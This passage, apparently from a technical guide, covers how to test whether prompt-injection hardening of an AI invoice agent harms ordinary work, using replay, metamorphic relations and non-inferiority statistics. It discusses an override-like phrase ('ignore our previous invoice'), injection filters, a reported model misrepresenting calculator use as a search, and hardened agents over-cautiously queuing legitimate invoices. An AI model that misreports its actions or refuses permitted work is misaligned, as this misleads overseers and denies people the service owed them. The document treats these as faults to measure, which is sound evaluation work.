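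Hardening makes a shifted fingerprint even harder to interpret, because it is supposed to change what the agent does. An agent that can write only to approved addresses will send fewer messages, and one that stops obeying planted instructions will take fewer steps. The T² test detects such changes but doesn't show whether they were intended, and with enough runs it will detect even trivial ones. Testing only benign tasks removes some of the intended changes, but a new prompt rule may still lead the agent to write shorter reports that are just as good.

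Fingerprints can also miss a loss. When the agent has to guess a masked order number, its extra search changes the fingerprint, but right and wrong guesses look the same because the 14 numbers don't include which order it chose. The accounts team could still use fingerprints to decide which traces to read.

### Replaying recorded traffic

The company already has traces of the original agent's real work. Bhardwaj points out that stored traces can serve as the baseline, so only the new version needs fresh runs, which roughly halves the cost. The comparison is fair only if nothing but the hardening has changed since the company recorded the traces. If the provider has updated the model, for example, the effect of that update would look like an effect of the hardening.

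Reusing recorded tool results also saves work. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes "mock replay", in which a new model or prompt receives the tool results from an old run instead of calling the tools. The software then compares the two versions' conclusions at each step. Testers don't have to build a test environment, and the replay can't send a payment by accident.

Replay becomes unreliable when the hardened agent makes a different call from the original. The original invoice agent read an order number and looked it up. The hardened agent sees asterisks instead and searches the vendor's open orders, but the recording has no result for that search. If the replay software returns the next recorded result anyway, the agent receives the details of the correct order and the test misses the fault. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder that by default stops with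 an error if a call has no recorded response or if a recorded response goes unused. The tester should count such a stop as a divergence that needs a live run, since it shows only that the two versions acted differently.

Gonuguntla measured how soon a coding agent diverges from a recorded run when a different model takes over. The experiment used two models and about 900 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to real software. Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment as it was 30% or 70% of the way through a recorded run, then let either the same model or the other one continue. After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the recording in 74% to 77% of cases. When the same model continued, its first action differed in 6% of cases for one model and 35% for the other.

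A replay is valid only until the agent's first different action, because the recorded results from then on no longer match its situation. When the model was switched early, only 3% to 8% of the recorded steps came before the first different action. When the smaller model took over late from the larger one, 39% did, compared with 86% when the larger model continued. These switches resemble model routing. Adding a prompt rule may change an agent's actions less than switching models does, but Gonuguntla did not test that.

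Gonuguntla also checked whether recordings could predict the results of these switches, using the second model's own recorded run on each task as the prediction. These predictions missed all three switches that led to success and included two successes that did not happen. There are very few cases because the models rarely solved any task.

The remedy is to replay the recorded run up to the point where the change acts and to run everything after it live. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) built a tool that lets the tester choose which steps to replay and which to run live. They tried it on six recorded incidents, including a payment in the wrong currency, for which the fix was a new check in a tool. When every step was replayed, the test failed both the faulty and the repaired code, because the new check never ran. When the tool ran live, the test gave the right verdict on all six. The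 incidents were short and used simulated model responses, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often it would catch a fault in practice.

The kind of hardening determines where the live part should begin. A new check in the payment tool acts late, so the tester can replay the email, the lookups and the model's decision to pay. A filter on incoming email acts at the first step, so almost the whole run has to be live. The tester must also pass the recorded email through the filter, or the hardened agent will read an order number that it would never see in real use.

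The recorder can cause the opposite mistake. Chawla and Koul's tool removes secrets before it stores a run, which is sensible for emails that contain bank details. But if the company's recorder masks long digit strings just as the new filter does, both agents will get asterisks in the test and make similar guesses, so the test won't show the filter's effect.

Live steps need an environment to act on, and a trace contains only the parts of it that the agent looked at. The original agent may have opened one order and never listed the vendor's other four. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a way to rebuild the missing parts of the environment for coding tasks. An agent reconstructs the files and software, and the tester then repeats the original tool calls to see whether they give the recorded results. Passing this check shows that the environment is right for the path the original agent took, but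 not for steps that only the hardened agent takes. A nightly copy of the accounts database would be more reliable.

### Replay at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a simpler form of replay on a much larger scale. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last response and has a new model write a replacement. Because the earlier conversation stays fixed and the test ends after that response, the method avoids most of the divergence problem, but it can't show how an early mistake affects later steps. OpenAI used it to predict how often new models would misbehave, though the company says it could measure any property.

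For agents, OpenAI replayed 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, using a language model to simulate the tools. When the simulating model had little information, a second model misclassified simulated runs as real 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had the original run, the project's files, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to other sources. Realistic simulation may still not be enough for payments, where a simulated tool could return a plausible order that the vendor never had.

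The company also ran the equivalent of an original-against-original control. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what the model had originally done. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference had to come from the replay or from chance.

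This control explained the largest errors. For one kind of misbehavior, using a web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search, Williams and colleagues had predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. They attribute most of that error to differences between the replay and the real product, and estimate that with a perfect replay environment their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. If the accounts team replays only the hardened agent and compares it with the original's real record, it could mistake a similar flaw in its own replay for an effect of the filter.

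### Errors that both agents share

Differential testing cannot detect an error that both versions make. Suppose a vendor sends a credit note, which means the vendor owes the company money, and both agents treat it as an invoice and pay it. The end states match, so no reviewer sees the case. Davis and Weyuker's pseudo-oracle reduced this risk by having a separate team write the second program. The original and hardened agents usually share the same model, the same tools and most of the same prompt, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes.

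Hardening does not cause a shared error of this kind, and the error does not break the preservation condition. It matters because the company might take a high rate of agreement as evidence that the agent does its job well.

Sometimes, though, a safety change does cause the loss, and the test misses it because the change affects both agents. If the masking filter runs on the mail server, the "original" agent may receive masked emails too. The same happens when a model provider adds a safeguard to a model that both agents use. In that case, older recordings of the original agent may be the only evidence of how it behaved before the safeguard.

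To find shared errors, someone has to examine cases where the agents agree. The behavioral invariants can do part of this automatically because they apply to each run separately. A clerk can also check a small random sample of the matching payments, including some from each kind of invoice that the hardening might affect.

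## Metamorphic relations: checking related runs against each other

If the original and hardened agents both pay credit notes as if they were invoices, comparing them shows no difference. Comparing related runs of the same agent can still reveal the error. A tester can take an ordinary invoice, turn it into a credit note for the same amount, and run the agent on both documents. The agent should pay only the invoice. If it pays both, the tester can tell it made a mistake without looking up what the company owes.

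The rule that connects the two runs is a metamorphic relation, like the rule about the two sines. A tester can check it without an answer key or the original agent. But to find out what hardening changed, the tester has to check the same relations on the original agent, which will break some of them too.

### Source runs and follow-up runs

Testers usually set aside tests that a program has already passed. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed the method as a way to learn more from them. They assumed that the program still contained a fault, and used the input and output of a passed test to design another test that might expose it.

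One of their examples is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Given three equations, it returned the correct solution. Swapping two of the equations can't change the solution, but after the swap the faulty program reported that no solution existed. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have revealed the fault.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the usual formal definition. For a program f and two or more inputs x₁, …, xₙ, a metamorphic relation is an implication from a relation between the inputs to a relation between the outputs:

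Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

In the example, the input relation Rᵢ holds when both inputs contain the same equations in a different order, and the output relation Rₒ holds when the solutions are equal. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input. An agent given these inputs produces a source run and a follow-up run. A violation occurs when Rᵢ holds but Rₒ does not.

The relation must be a necessary property, one that every correct program has. As with the sines, a violation then proves that at least one run went wrong, but both runs can be wrong and still satisfy the relation.

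### Comparing end states instead of text

Cho and colleagues tested language models on text tasks, so they often had to decide whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing. For agents, a tester can compare what the two runs did. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, calls such a rule an action metamorphic relation and defines it as a pair (φ, ψ). The function φ changes the task description, and ψ specifies how the end states must relate. In most cases a goal checker v, which sees the state before and after a run, must give both runs the same verdict:

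v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀)

Here S₀ is the starting state, and S_f and S′_f are the end states of the source and follow-up runs. The agent may take different steps and write different messages.

Writing v would require the accounts team to produce an answer key, so the team can compare the two end states instead. Two runs match if they make the same payments (vendor, amount and order) and leave the same invoices in the clerk's queue. If the company would accept either of two results for some invoice, the relation has to allow both. As in differential testing, each run needs its own fresh copy of the records.

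Gupta tested agents built on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. The agents received each task in its original wording, with light changes and with heavier ones. The light changes were synonyms, other date formats and a different order of constraints. The heavier changes added paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. Half of these runs also included simulated faults, such as timeouts. Including a separate test of fault types, the study had 1,280 runs.

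Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% (155 of 160 runs) on the original wording to 88.1% (141 of 160) with the heavier changes. GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Some of the loss may have little to do with wording, because a correction partway through makes a task harder.

Gupta also scored the runs with checkers that used the goal, and reported pass rates instead of the pairs of runs that violated a relation. Gains on some tasks may therefore hide losses on others.

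### Six relations for the invoice agent

Gupta's relations cover rewording, reordering, splitting, irrelevant information and dates. Hardening calls for a few more, because filters react to particular words and permission limits change the list of tools. The accounts team could use these six:

| Relation | Change from source to follow-up | What must stay the same | Hardening that might break it |
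|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Kindly settle the attached invoice" becomes "The attached invoice is due" | The payment | A prompt rule that makes the agent suspicious of requests in email |
| Order number format | 4500017238 becomes 4500-017-238 | The order on the payment | The filter that masks long digit strings |
| Unrelated email | The inbox also contains a trade newsletter | The payment for the invoice | A classifier that scans everything the model reads |
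| Tool order | The payment tool comes last in the tool list instead of first | Payments and messages | A permission limit that removes or replaces tools |
| Harmless word | "Plastic fittings" becomes "injection-molded fittings" | The payment | A filter that looks for signs of prompt injection |
| Split task | One email with two invoices becomes two emails with one invoice each | The payments taken together | A fallback that stays on after the first email triggers it |

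The order number relation can expose the masking filter. The filter masks long digit strings, so it masks the order number in the source run but not in the follow-up run, where hyphens break up the digits. When the hardened agent guesses the masked number wrong, the two payments go to different orders and the relation fails.

When the agent guesses the order number correctly, the end states match and the relation holds. To catch those runs too, the tester can compare where the agent got the number. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), for software in which a language model reads an uploaded file and makes a decision. They supplied the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV, and asked the model to list the facts behind its decision. In 25% of cases, the facts differed substantially between formats. In over a third of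 those cases the decision stayed the same, which Zhang and colleagues call a "silent violation".

The tool order relation helps explain a loss as well as find it. If a permission limit removes two tools from the list, the remaining ones move up, and an agent that favors tools near the top may choose differently. Shuffling the remaining tools shows whether their position affects the agent's choice.

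The split task relation compares the combined result of two inputs with the result of one. The agent may write two reports instead of one, so the tester should compare the reports' claims and ignore the number of reports.

A follow-up input has to remain a benign task on which the company wants the old behavior. Some changes that look harmless do not meet this requirement:

- "Apply this invoice to order 4500017238" means much the same as an invoice that cites the order, but it is phrased as an instruction. The company may want the hardened agent to treat it differently.
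- "Please ignore our previous invoice" resembles a common attack phrase, so it looks like a good harmless-word test. But it also changes what the company owes.
- A reminder from the same vendor is not an unrelated email, because it may mention a new due date.

A relation can also cover efficiency. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a test of agents that plan household tasks in a simulator. The test reports a violation if the agent finds a more efficient plan in a related scenario than in the original one, even if it completes the task both times. The accounts team could likewise require that adding a newsletter to the inbox does not double the number of tool calls.

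### An easier version of the same task

Sometimes a tester can't say that two runs should end the same way but knows that one task is easier than the other. An agent that succeeds on the harder version shouldn't fail on the easier one. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) developed this idea for neural networks that play simple games. In one game, the network steers a car through traffic on a two-lane highway. If the car crashes, the network may have steered badly, or the traffic may have made the crash unavoidable. Determining which directly would require knowing the best possible way to drive.

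Their solution was to make the traffic lighter by removing a car or moving it out of the way. Any driver who could get through the heavier traffic could get through the lighter traffic by making the same moves. If the network gets through the heavier traffic but crashes in the lighter traffic, the crash was avoidable.

Eniser and colleagues call the easier state a relaxation of the harder one, and the proof takes one line. Let F(π, s) be the probability that the agent π fails from state s, and F*(s) the lowest probability that any agent could achieve. Let t be a relaxation of s, so that F*(t) ≤ F*(s). If π fails more often from t than from s, then:

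F(π, t) > F(π, s) ≥ F*(s) ≥ F*(t)

The agent therefore fails from t more often than it has to. Estimating these probabilities takes many runs, so Eniser and colleagues also used a faster check that compares single runs with the same random seed, which determines the game's chance events. They note that this is only an approximation, because a decision that causes a crash under one seed may be a good one under most others. Across three games, they found thousands of distinct bugs, even in well-trained networks.

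For the invoice agent, extra information makes a task easier. One test pairs an invoice that cites an order with a copy that adds the line, "These goods arrived on March 3; your warehouse signed for them." An agent that can handle the first invoice could handle the second by ignoring the line. But a hardened agent might take the line as an attempt to influence it and send the invoice to the clerk. If it pays the first invoice and not the second, the added caution has stopped it from doing legitimate work.

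The masking filter, by contrast, would probably pass this kind of test, because a vendor with four open orders is easier to handle than one with five, even for an agent that is guessing.

The tester has to be able to recognize failure, which is easy when a car crashes. For the invoice agent, failure could mean breaking one of the invariants or queuing an invoice that it had enough information to pay. The change should also be small, because if the easier task is trivial, even a poor agent will complete it and the test won't reveal any faults. The accounts team should compare failure rates over several runs of each version.

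### Counting violations before and after hardening

Agents break metamorphic relations even without a safety intervention. Zhang and colleagues made no safety change when they tested four commercial services, built on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-Long, on 1,000 cases from medicine, lending and other fields. Each service processed each case three times in each of four file formats, for 48,000 runs in total. In 41% of comparisons, the decision was not the same in all four formats.

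Some of the 41% must be due to chance rather than file format. Zhang and colleagues also repeated runs with the same file and often got different decisions from the services, even though they had set the models to vary as little as possible. A company that tested only its hardened agent and found a similar rate might wrongly blame the hardening for all of it.

The remedy is to run the same pairs on both agents, calculate each relation's violation rate for each agent, and attribute only the increase to hardening. Cho and colleagues suggest a similar check after any change to a model's training, prompts or design.

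Suppose the accounts team applies the order number relation to 300 invoices. The original agent violates it in 12 of the 300 pairs, or 4%. The hardened agent violates it in 33, or 11%. The increase is 7 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much the result would vary by chance, is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 / 300 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 300) ≈ 0.021

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 3 to about 11 points. The team can be fairly confident that hardening made the agent more sensitive to the format of order numbers, but the size of the increase is uncertain. The original agent's 12 violations are worth investigating too, but the filter did not cause them.

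The calculation treats the pairs as independent, so 300 different invoices are better than 50 invoices repeated six times. The team should also break the result down by invoice type. If all the new violations come from vendors with several similar open orders, and those vendors account for 60 of the 300 invoices, the increase for those invoices is 35 points.

Running each invoice twice without changes tests the identity relation, whose violation rate is the noise floor. If that rate stays at 3% for both agents while the order number violation rate rises from 4% to 11%, the format is probably responsible. If the identity rate also rises from 3% to 10%, the hardened agent has become more erratic in general. A filter that forces the agent to guess can produce either pattern, depending on whether the agent guesses the same way each time.

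### The agent that always fails

A hardened agent that sends every invoice to the clerk satisfies all six relations in the table, because rewording the email, adding a newsletter or shuffling the tools doesn't change where it sends the invoice.

The problem begins well before an agent fails every time. The violation rate follows the noise-floor formula, 2p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, if runs are independent, the change of input has no effect, and all failures look alike. Violations then rise as the success rate falls from 100% to 50%, and decrease as it falls further.

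| Success rate | Pairs that differ | Pairs that differ or contain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 18% | 19% |
| 75% | 38% | 44% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 38% | 94% |
| 10% | 18% | 99% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

By this formula, an agent that succeeds 94% of the time and one that succeeds 6% of the time both have a violation rate of 11%. If an agent's success rate fell from 50% to 10% after hardening, its violation rate would drop from 50% to 18%, and the agent would appear to have improved. In practice, failures often differ, for example when the agent picks different wrong orders, which makes more of them visible.

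Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier research and tested 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, which were already fairly old. The tasks were answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment and identifying how two things in a text are related. Across about 561,000 groups of related inputs, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average.

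The researchers had correct answers for the source inputs, so they could check what the relations missed. The source answer was wrong in about 37% of groups, but the relation failed in only 10% and held in the other 27%, so the relations missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong source answers. They did better on follow-up inputs, which had no answer key. In 11% of groups, the source answer was right but the relation failed, which often pointed to an error in the follow-up answer.

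*Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (De Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 19 science, mathematics and economics problems, each in its original form and seven altered versions. Each model attempted each version once. The researchers scored each solution by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, and called a result stable if the score changed by less than 0.05.

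| Model | Average score | Stable results |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-4-70B | 0.667 | 50.7% |
| Hermes-4-405B | 0.618 | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.529 | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.514 | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.470 | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.445 | 27.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.441 | 64.5% |

The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, ranked fourth by score, and the model with the highest score was stable only about half the time. The score measures text similarity, which is a rough measure of correctness, and each version was attempted only once, so chance could have affected the results considerably. Still, when a company routes some requests to another model, fewer violations don't show that the other model does better work.

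Model size is a poor guide to how consistent a fallback model will be. De Zarzà and colleagues conclude that smaller models tend to be more stable than larger ones in the same family, and their table supports this for Qwen3. But by the same measure, gpt-oss-120b was far more stable than gpt-oss-20b, and the larger Hermes model was more stable than the smaller one.

Relations that require equal results also need a progress condition, such as requiring the agent to pay any invoice that matches an approved, open order. A pair then passes only if the results match and both runs meet the condition. If the condition catches every failure, the violation rate becomes 1 − p². The last column of the first table shows this rate, which rises steadily as the agent gets worse. The tester should record mismatches and progress failures separately because they indicate different faults.

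Some relations require the results to differ, and these catch agents that always do the same thing. For example, the tester can replace the order number on an invoice with that of another open order of similar size from the same vendor. The payment should then go to that order. But the masking filter turns both numbers into the same asterisks. If the hardened agent always guesses the vendor's oldest order, both payments go there and the relation fails. Rewording the email would not have revealed this, because the agent would have made the same wrong guess each time.

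### False alarms

A violation proves a fault only if the relation is valid for the pair of runs being compared. In the sine example, the relation is mathematically guaranteed to hold. With natural language, a relation may be sound in general and still fail for a particular sentence.

Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged that 62% were real faults. The other 38% were false alarms. They took equal numbers from each combination of model, task and relation, so the share among all violations may be different. Most false alarms had one of two causes:

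- The transformation changed the input too much or too little. In one case, a rule that introduces spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader might not recognize.
- The comparison misjudged the outputs. The software sometimes failed to see that "unknown" and a similar reply meant the same thing. It also counted "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when the question was how Charles II was related to Charles I, although both are correct.

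The first cause was more common. The second didn't occur in the task where models chose one of three labels, because software can compare labels exactly. It can also compare end states exactly, such as two order numbers, so the accounts team should expect most of its false alarms to come from follow-up emails that don't mean what the tester intended.

Repeating a test doesn't reliably expose false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed groups nine more times each. Only 28% failed all ten times, so many violations depended partly on chance. But among the hand-checked false alarms caused by a bad transformation, 46% failed every time, because each rerun uses the same faulty input, such as a misleading follow-up email.

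Subtracting the original agent's violation rate removes many false alarms, because a bad follow-up email will often mislead both agents. It doesn't help when the agents rightly react differently. If a rewording accidentally turns a vendor's remark into a command, the original agent may obey it while the hardened agent correctly sends the email to a clerk. The pair then counts as a new violation, although the hardened agent did what the company wanted. Someone should read the pairs where only the hardened agent violates the relation, of which there are at most 33 in the 300-invoice example.

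### Who vouches for a relation

Someone has to decide whether a relation is valid. Zheng and colleagues point out that a relation that is too weak misses faults, and one that is too strong raises false alarms. Checks on single runs involve the same trade-off.

*LGMT* (2026) tests the reasoning of language models with pairs of logically equivalent statements. For example, "if A, then B" is equivalent to "if not B, then not A", so a model that accepts one and rejects the other has made an error. Logic guarantees the equivalence, so no one has to judge whether the two statements mean the same thing.

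The accounts team can get similar certainty for a few of its relations. A short program can look up the original and reformatted order numbers in the order system and confirm that they lead to the same record before the team uses the reformatted one. Shuffling the tool list needs no judgment. For rewording and harmless words, the head of accounts has to confirm that the company would pay both invoices the same way, and the security team has to confirm that the follow-up does not resemble a real attack too closely.

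Language models can propose metamorphic relations. In an early experiment described by Zheng and colleagues, ChatGPT suggested relations for nine systems. Some were correct, including some for systems that nobody had tested this way before, but many were vague, unjustified or wrong. In a later study of 37 systems, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 proposed valid relations that human testers had overlooked, along with others that only sounded plausible. Results improve when the model has to check its own proposals and experts correct them. For a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, this approach produced all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

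For the invoice agent, a model might generate the relation that doubling the quantity on an invoice should double the payment. This relation fails when the larger invoice exceeds the approved order, because the agent should then pay nothing and send the invoice to the clerk. An engineer might miss this exception, which an accountant would probably notice at once.

Models can also write the follow-up inputs. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 for the more complex rewrites, and they acknowledge a possible bias because they also tested Hermes 2. The accounts team should reword emails with a different model from the agent's. Ordinary code can then check that each reworded email has the same vendor, amount and order number as the original, and discard any that don't before either agent sees them.

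## How many runs it takes to show that nothing was lost

Regression suites, side-by-side runs and metamorphic relations all produce counts, such as how many invoices each agent handled correctly. A large enough drop in the count shows that hardening made the agent worse at its task. A small drop, or none, is harder to interpret, because the test may have had too few runs to detect a loss.

Suppose the accounts team runs both agents once on each of 200 ordinary invoices. The original passes 180 and the hardened agent passes 172:

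| | Hardened agent passes | Hardened agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Original passes | 166 | 14 |
| Original fails | 6 | 14 |

The hardened agent lost 14 invoices and gained 6. The net loss is 8 invoices, or 4 percentage points. The exact version of McNemar's test treats these 20 changed results as coin tosses, because hardening that made no difference would be as likely to cause a gain as a loss. The chance that 20 tosses split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6, in either direction, is:

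2 × [C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Here C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 20. Researchers usually call a difference significant if this probability is below 0.05. The team can therefore report that it found no significant difference, but it can't claim that the hardened agent works as well as before.

### Why a non-significant result proves little

Suppose the team had used only 20 invoices, and the original agent passed 18 while the hardened agent passed 14, failing five that the original passed and passing one that it failed. The p-value would be 0.22, so this 20-point loss would look even less significant than the 4-point loss on 200 invoices. If "not significant" counts as a pass, a team can make a safety change more likely to be approved by testing it on fewer invoices.

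*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends a one-sided version of McNemar's test for finding degraded models. This version tests only for losses, which halves the p-value for the 200 invoices to 0.058. With 200 invoices, even the one-sided test would miss a true 4-point loss of this kind more than half the time.

The mistake is common in claims about compressed models, which, like hardened agents, are supposed to perform as well as before. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 published claims that compression kept a model's quality the same or nearly so. None had specified in advance how large a loss would count as negligible, and 10 included no number. Singh finds the claims unsupported by the evidence offered, but does not call any of them false.

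Hardening studies make similar claims. Pan and colleagues write that SkillGuard "decently preserves" benign work, even though success fell by 6.5 points. From the overall totals alone, the true loss could plausibly be as high as 14 points.

Very large tests have the opposite problem, because they make trivial losses statistically significant. A significant result therefore doesn't show that a loss is too large to accept. In one of Kübler and colleagues' experiments, storing some of a model's internal numbers less precisely lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Those figures imply that the loss was almost certainly real, but also almost certainly below 2 points.

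### The non-inferiority test

Drug regulators have long had to answer the second question. When a good treatment already exists, giving patients a placebo may be unethical, so researchers compare the new drug with the old one and try to show that it is not much worse. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, describes the method. The researchers first set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss they will accept. They then assume that the new drug is worse by at least that much, and they have to disprove this assumption with the trial data.

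For the agents, let L be the original's success rate minus the hardened agent's, and Δ the margin. The two hypotheses are:

- H₀: L ≥ Δ (the loss is unacceptable)
- H₁: L < Δ (the loss, if any, is acceptable)

The team rejects H₀ if the upper confidence bound on the loss is below Δ. With b lost tasks and c gained tasks out of n, the one-sided 95% bound is approximately:

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

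For the invoices, this is 0.04 + 1.645 × √19.68 / 200, or about 7.6 points. If the company had set a 5-point margin, the hardened agent would not meet it. The true loss could still be under 5 points, but the team hasn't ruled out a larger one, and under this test that lack of evidence counts against the change.

The bound and the measured loss can lead to different conclusions, as in these invented results. The upper end of each 90% interval is the one-sided 95% bound.

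| Measured loss | 90% interval | Conclusion with a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | −3 to 3 | Non-inferior |
| 0 points | −7 to 7 | Not shown, although the scores are equal |
| 2 points | 1 to 3 | Non-inferior, although the hardened agent really is worse |
| 8 points | 6 to 10 | Unacceptably worse |

A team has to set its margin before seeing the results, because almost any result can satisfy some margin. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activity of tool-calling models, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points in either direction after the researchers had seen the main results. All five comparisons they checked fell within it, but *PRISM* labels this analysis exploratory and says that nobody had independently established 7 points as negligible. A team without a margin can still report the smallest one its data would support, so that readers can compare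 it with the loss they would accept. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports such a figure for a different kind of test. For the invoices, the smallest margin is just above 7.6 points.

The FDA usually expects a margin that preserves a meaningful part of the old drug's benefit. The accounts team can start from the cost of errors. A 5-point margin on 1,000 monthly invoices allows up to 50 more failures a month. That may be tolerable if the failures are invoices waiting in a clerk's queue, but not if they are payments to the wrong vendor. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that make decisions, uses a 2-point margin and advises a smaller one where a wrong action costs much more than a review.

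The company should also keep comparing each new version with the original agent. If it hardens the agent four times and compares each version only with the one before, four losses of just under 5 points each could add up to almost 20.

The confidence level is also a choice. The FDA typically uses a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, which would raise the bound for the invoices to about 8.3 points. Some trials allow 5%. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites one of them, CAP-IT, which tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. CAP-IT set a margin of 8 points, and its main result was a difference of 0.1 points with an upper bound of 3.9.

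### Calculating the sample size

Before testing, the team can work out how many runs it needs. If each agent handles its own separate sample of invoices and both truly succeed with probability p, the number of runs per version is:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

α is the chance of accepting an agent whose loss equals the margin, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of accepting an agent that has lost nothing. For α = 5% and 80% power, the z-values are 1.645 and 0.842.

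If both agents handle the same invoices, the team can use the share d on which one passes and the other fails:

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × d / Δ²

| Margin | Runs per version, separate samples, 90% pass rate | Pairs of runs on the same tasks, 6% differing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 446 | 149 |
| 3 points | 1,237 | 413 |
| 2 points | 2,783 | 928 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed. Pairing reduces that number by about two-thirds here, but only because the agents tend to fail on the same invoices. If every invoice had the same 90% chance of success and the runs were independent, 18% of pairs would have different outcomes, and the second formula would give 446, the same as the first.

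The team therefore has to measure how often its own agents differ. In the 200-invoice test they differed on 10% of invoices, so the team needs 248 pairs. Even if hardening had not made the agent any worse overall, a test of 200 pairs would have had only about a 72% chance of ruling out a 5-point loss.

Singh uses the paired formula to plan tests of compressed models and shows that a benchmark's difficulty is a poor guide to how many questions a test needs. At a 2-point margin, MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, needs about 2,164 questions, but the harder GPQA needs only 749 because compression changes fewer answers on it. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models, about 71% were too small to show either a significant difference or equivalence within 2 points.

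For Singh's purpose, though, the formula underestimates the number of runs needed. Showing equivalence means ruling out a large gain as well as a large loss, so two tests have to succeed. If each test has an 80% chance of succeeding when the true difference is zero, both succeed only about 60% of the time. A company that cares only about losses needs just the test that rules out a large loss, so its chance of success is still 80%.

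All of these numbers apply only if hardening causes no loss. If the true loss is 2 points and the margin is 5, only 3 points separate them, and the required number of pairs rises from 149 to about 410. That number grows without limit as the true loss approaches the margin.

Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping tasks whose results are unlikely to change, since they add runs but no evidence about a difference. They cut one benchmark almost in half this way. In a non-inferiority test, the margin then has to be widened to match. If the accounts team removed 100 of its 200 invoices because both agents always pass them, the same net loss of 8 would rise from 4 points to 8, and the equivalent of the original 5-point margin would be 10 points.

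### Repeated runs and related invoices

As with the metamorphic pairs, different invoices usually tell the team more than repeated runs of the same ones. Suppose k tasks each run m times with each agent. The variance of the average loss is:

(σ_B² + σ_W² / m) / k

The first term, σ_B², measures how much the true loss differs from task to task, and σ_W² measures chance variation between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the second term.

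Imagine that both agents have a 90% chance of passing most invoices, but hardening reduces this to 10% for one invoice in twenty. The true average loss is 4 points. The standard error depends on how the team spends its runs:

| Test | Runs per version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 invoices, once each | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 invoices, 4 times each | 200 | 3.9 points |
| 200 invoices, once each | 200 | 3.2 points |
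| 50 invoices, 20 times each | 1,000 | 2.8 points |

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring the noise floor and for telling a consistent failure from an occasional one. To analyze them, the team should calculate the difference between the agents' success rates on each invoice. It can then average those differences and base the standard error on how much they vary. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives formulas for this kind of paired comparison and for tasks that come in related groups, or clusters.

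Invoices from the same vendor form a cluster. If the filter breaks one of them, it will probably break the others, so fifty invoices from five vendors may be closer to five pieces of evidence than to fifty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question, which creates a similar problem, so it resamples whole questions instead of single paraphrases. The accounts team could resample whole vendors in the same way. The paper also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

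### Several kinds of invoice

The preservation condition applies to each important kind of invoice, so the team may need several tests. If it tests 20 independent groups for a significant loss at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if hardening did nothing. Holm's correction limits this risk by requiring the smallest of m p-values to be below 0.05/m, the next smallest below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on.

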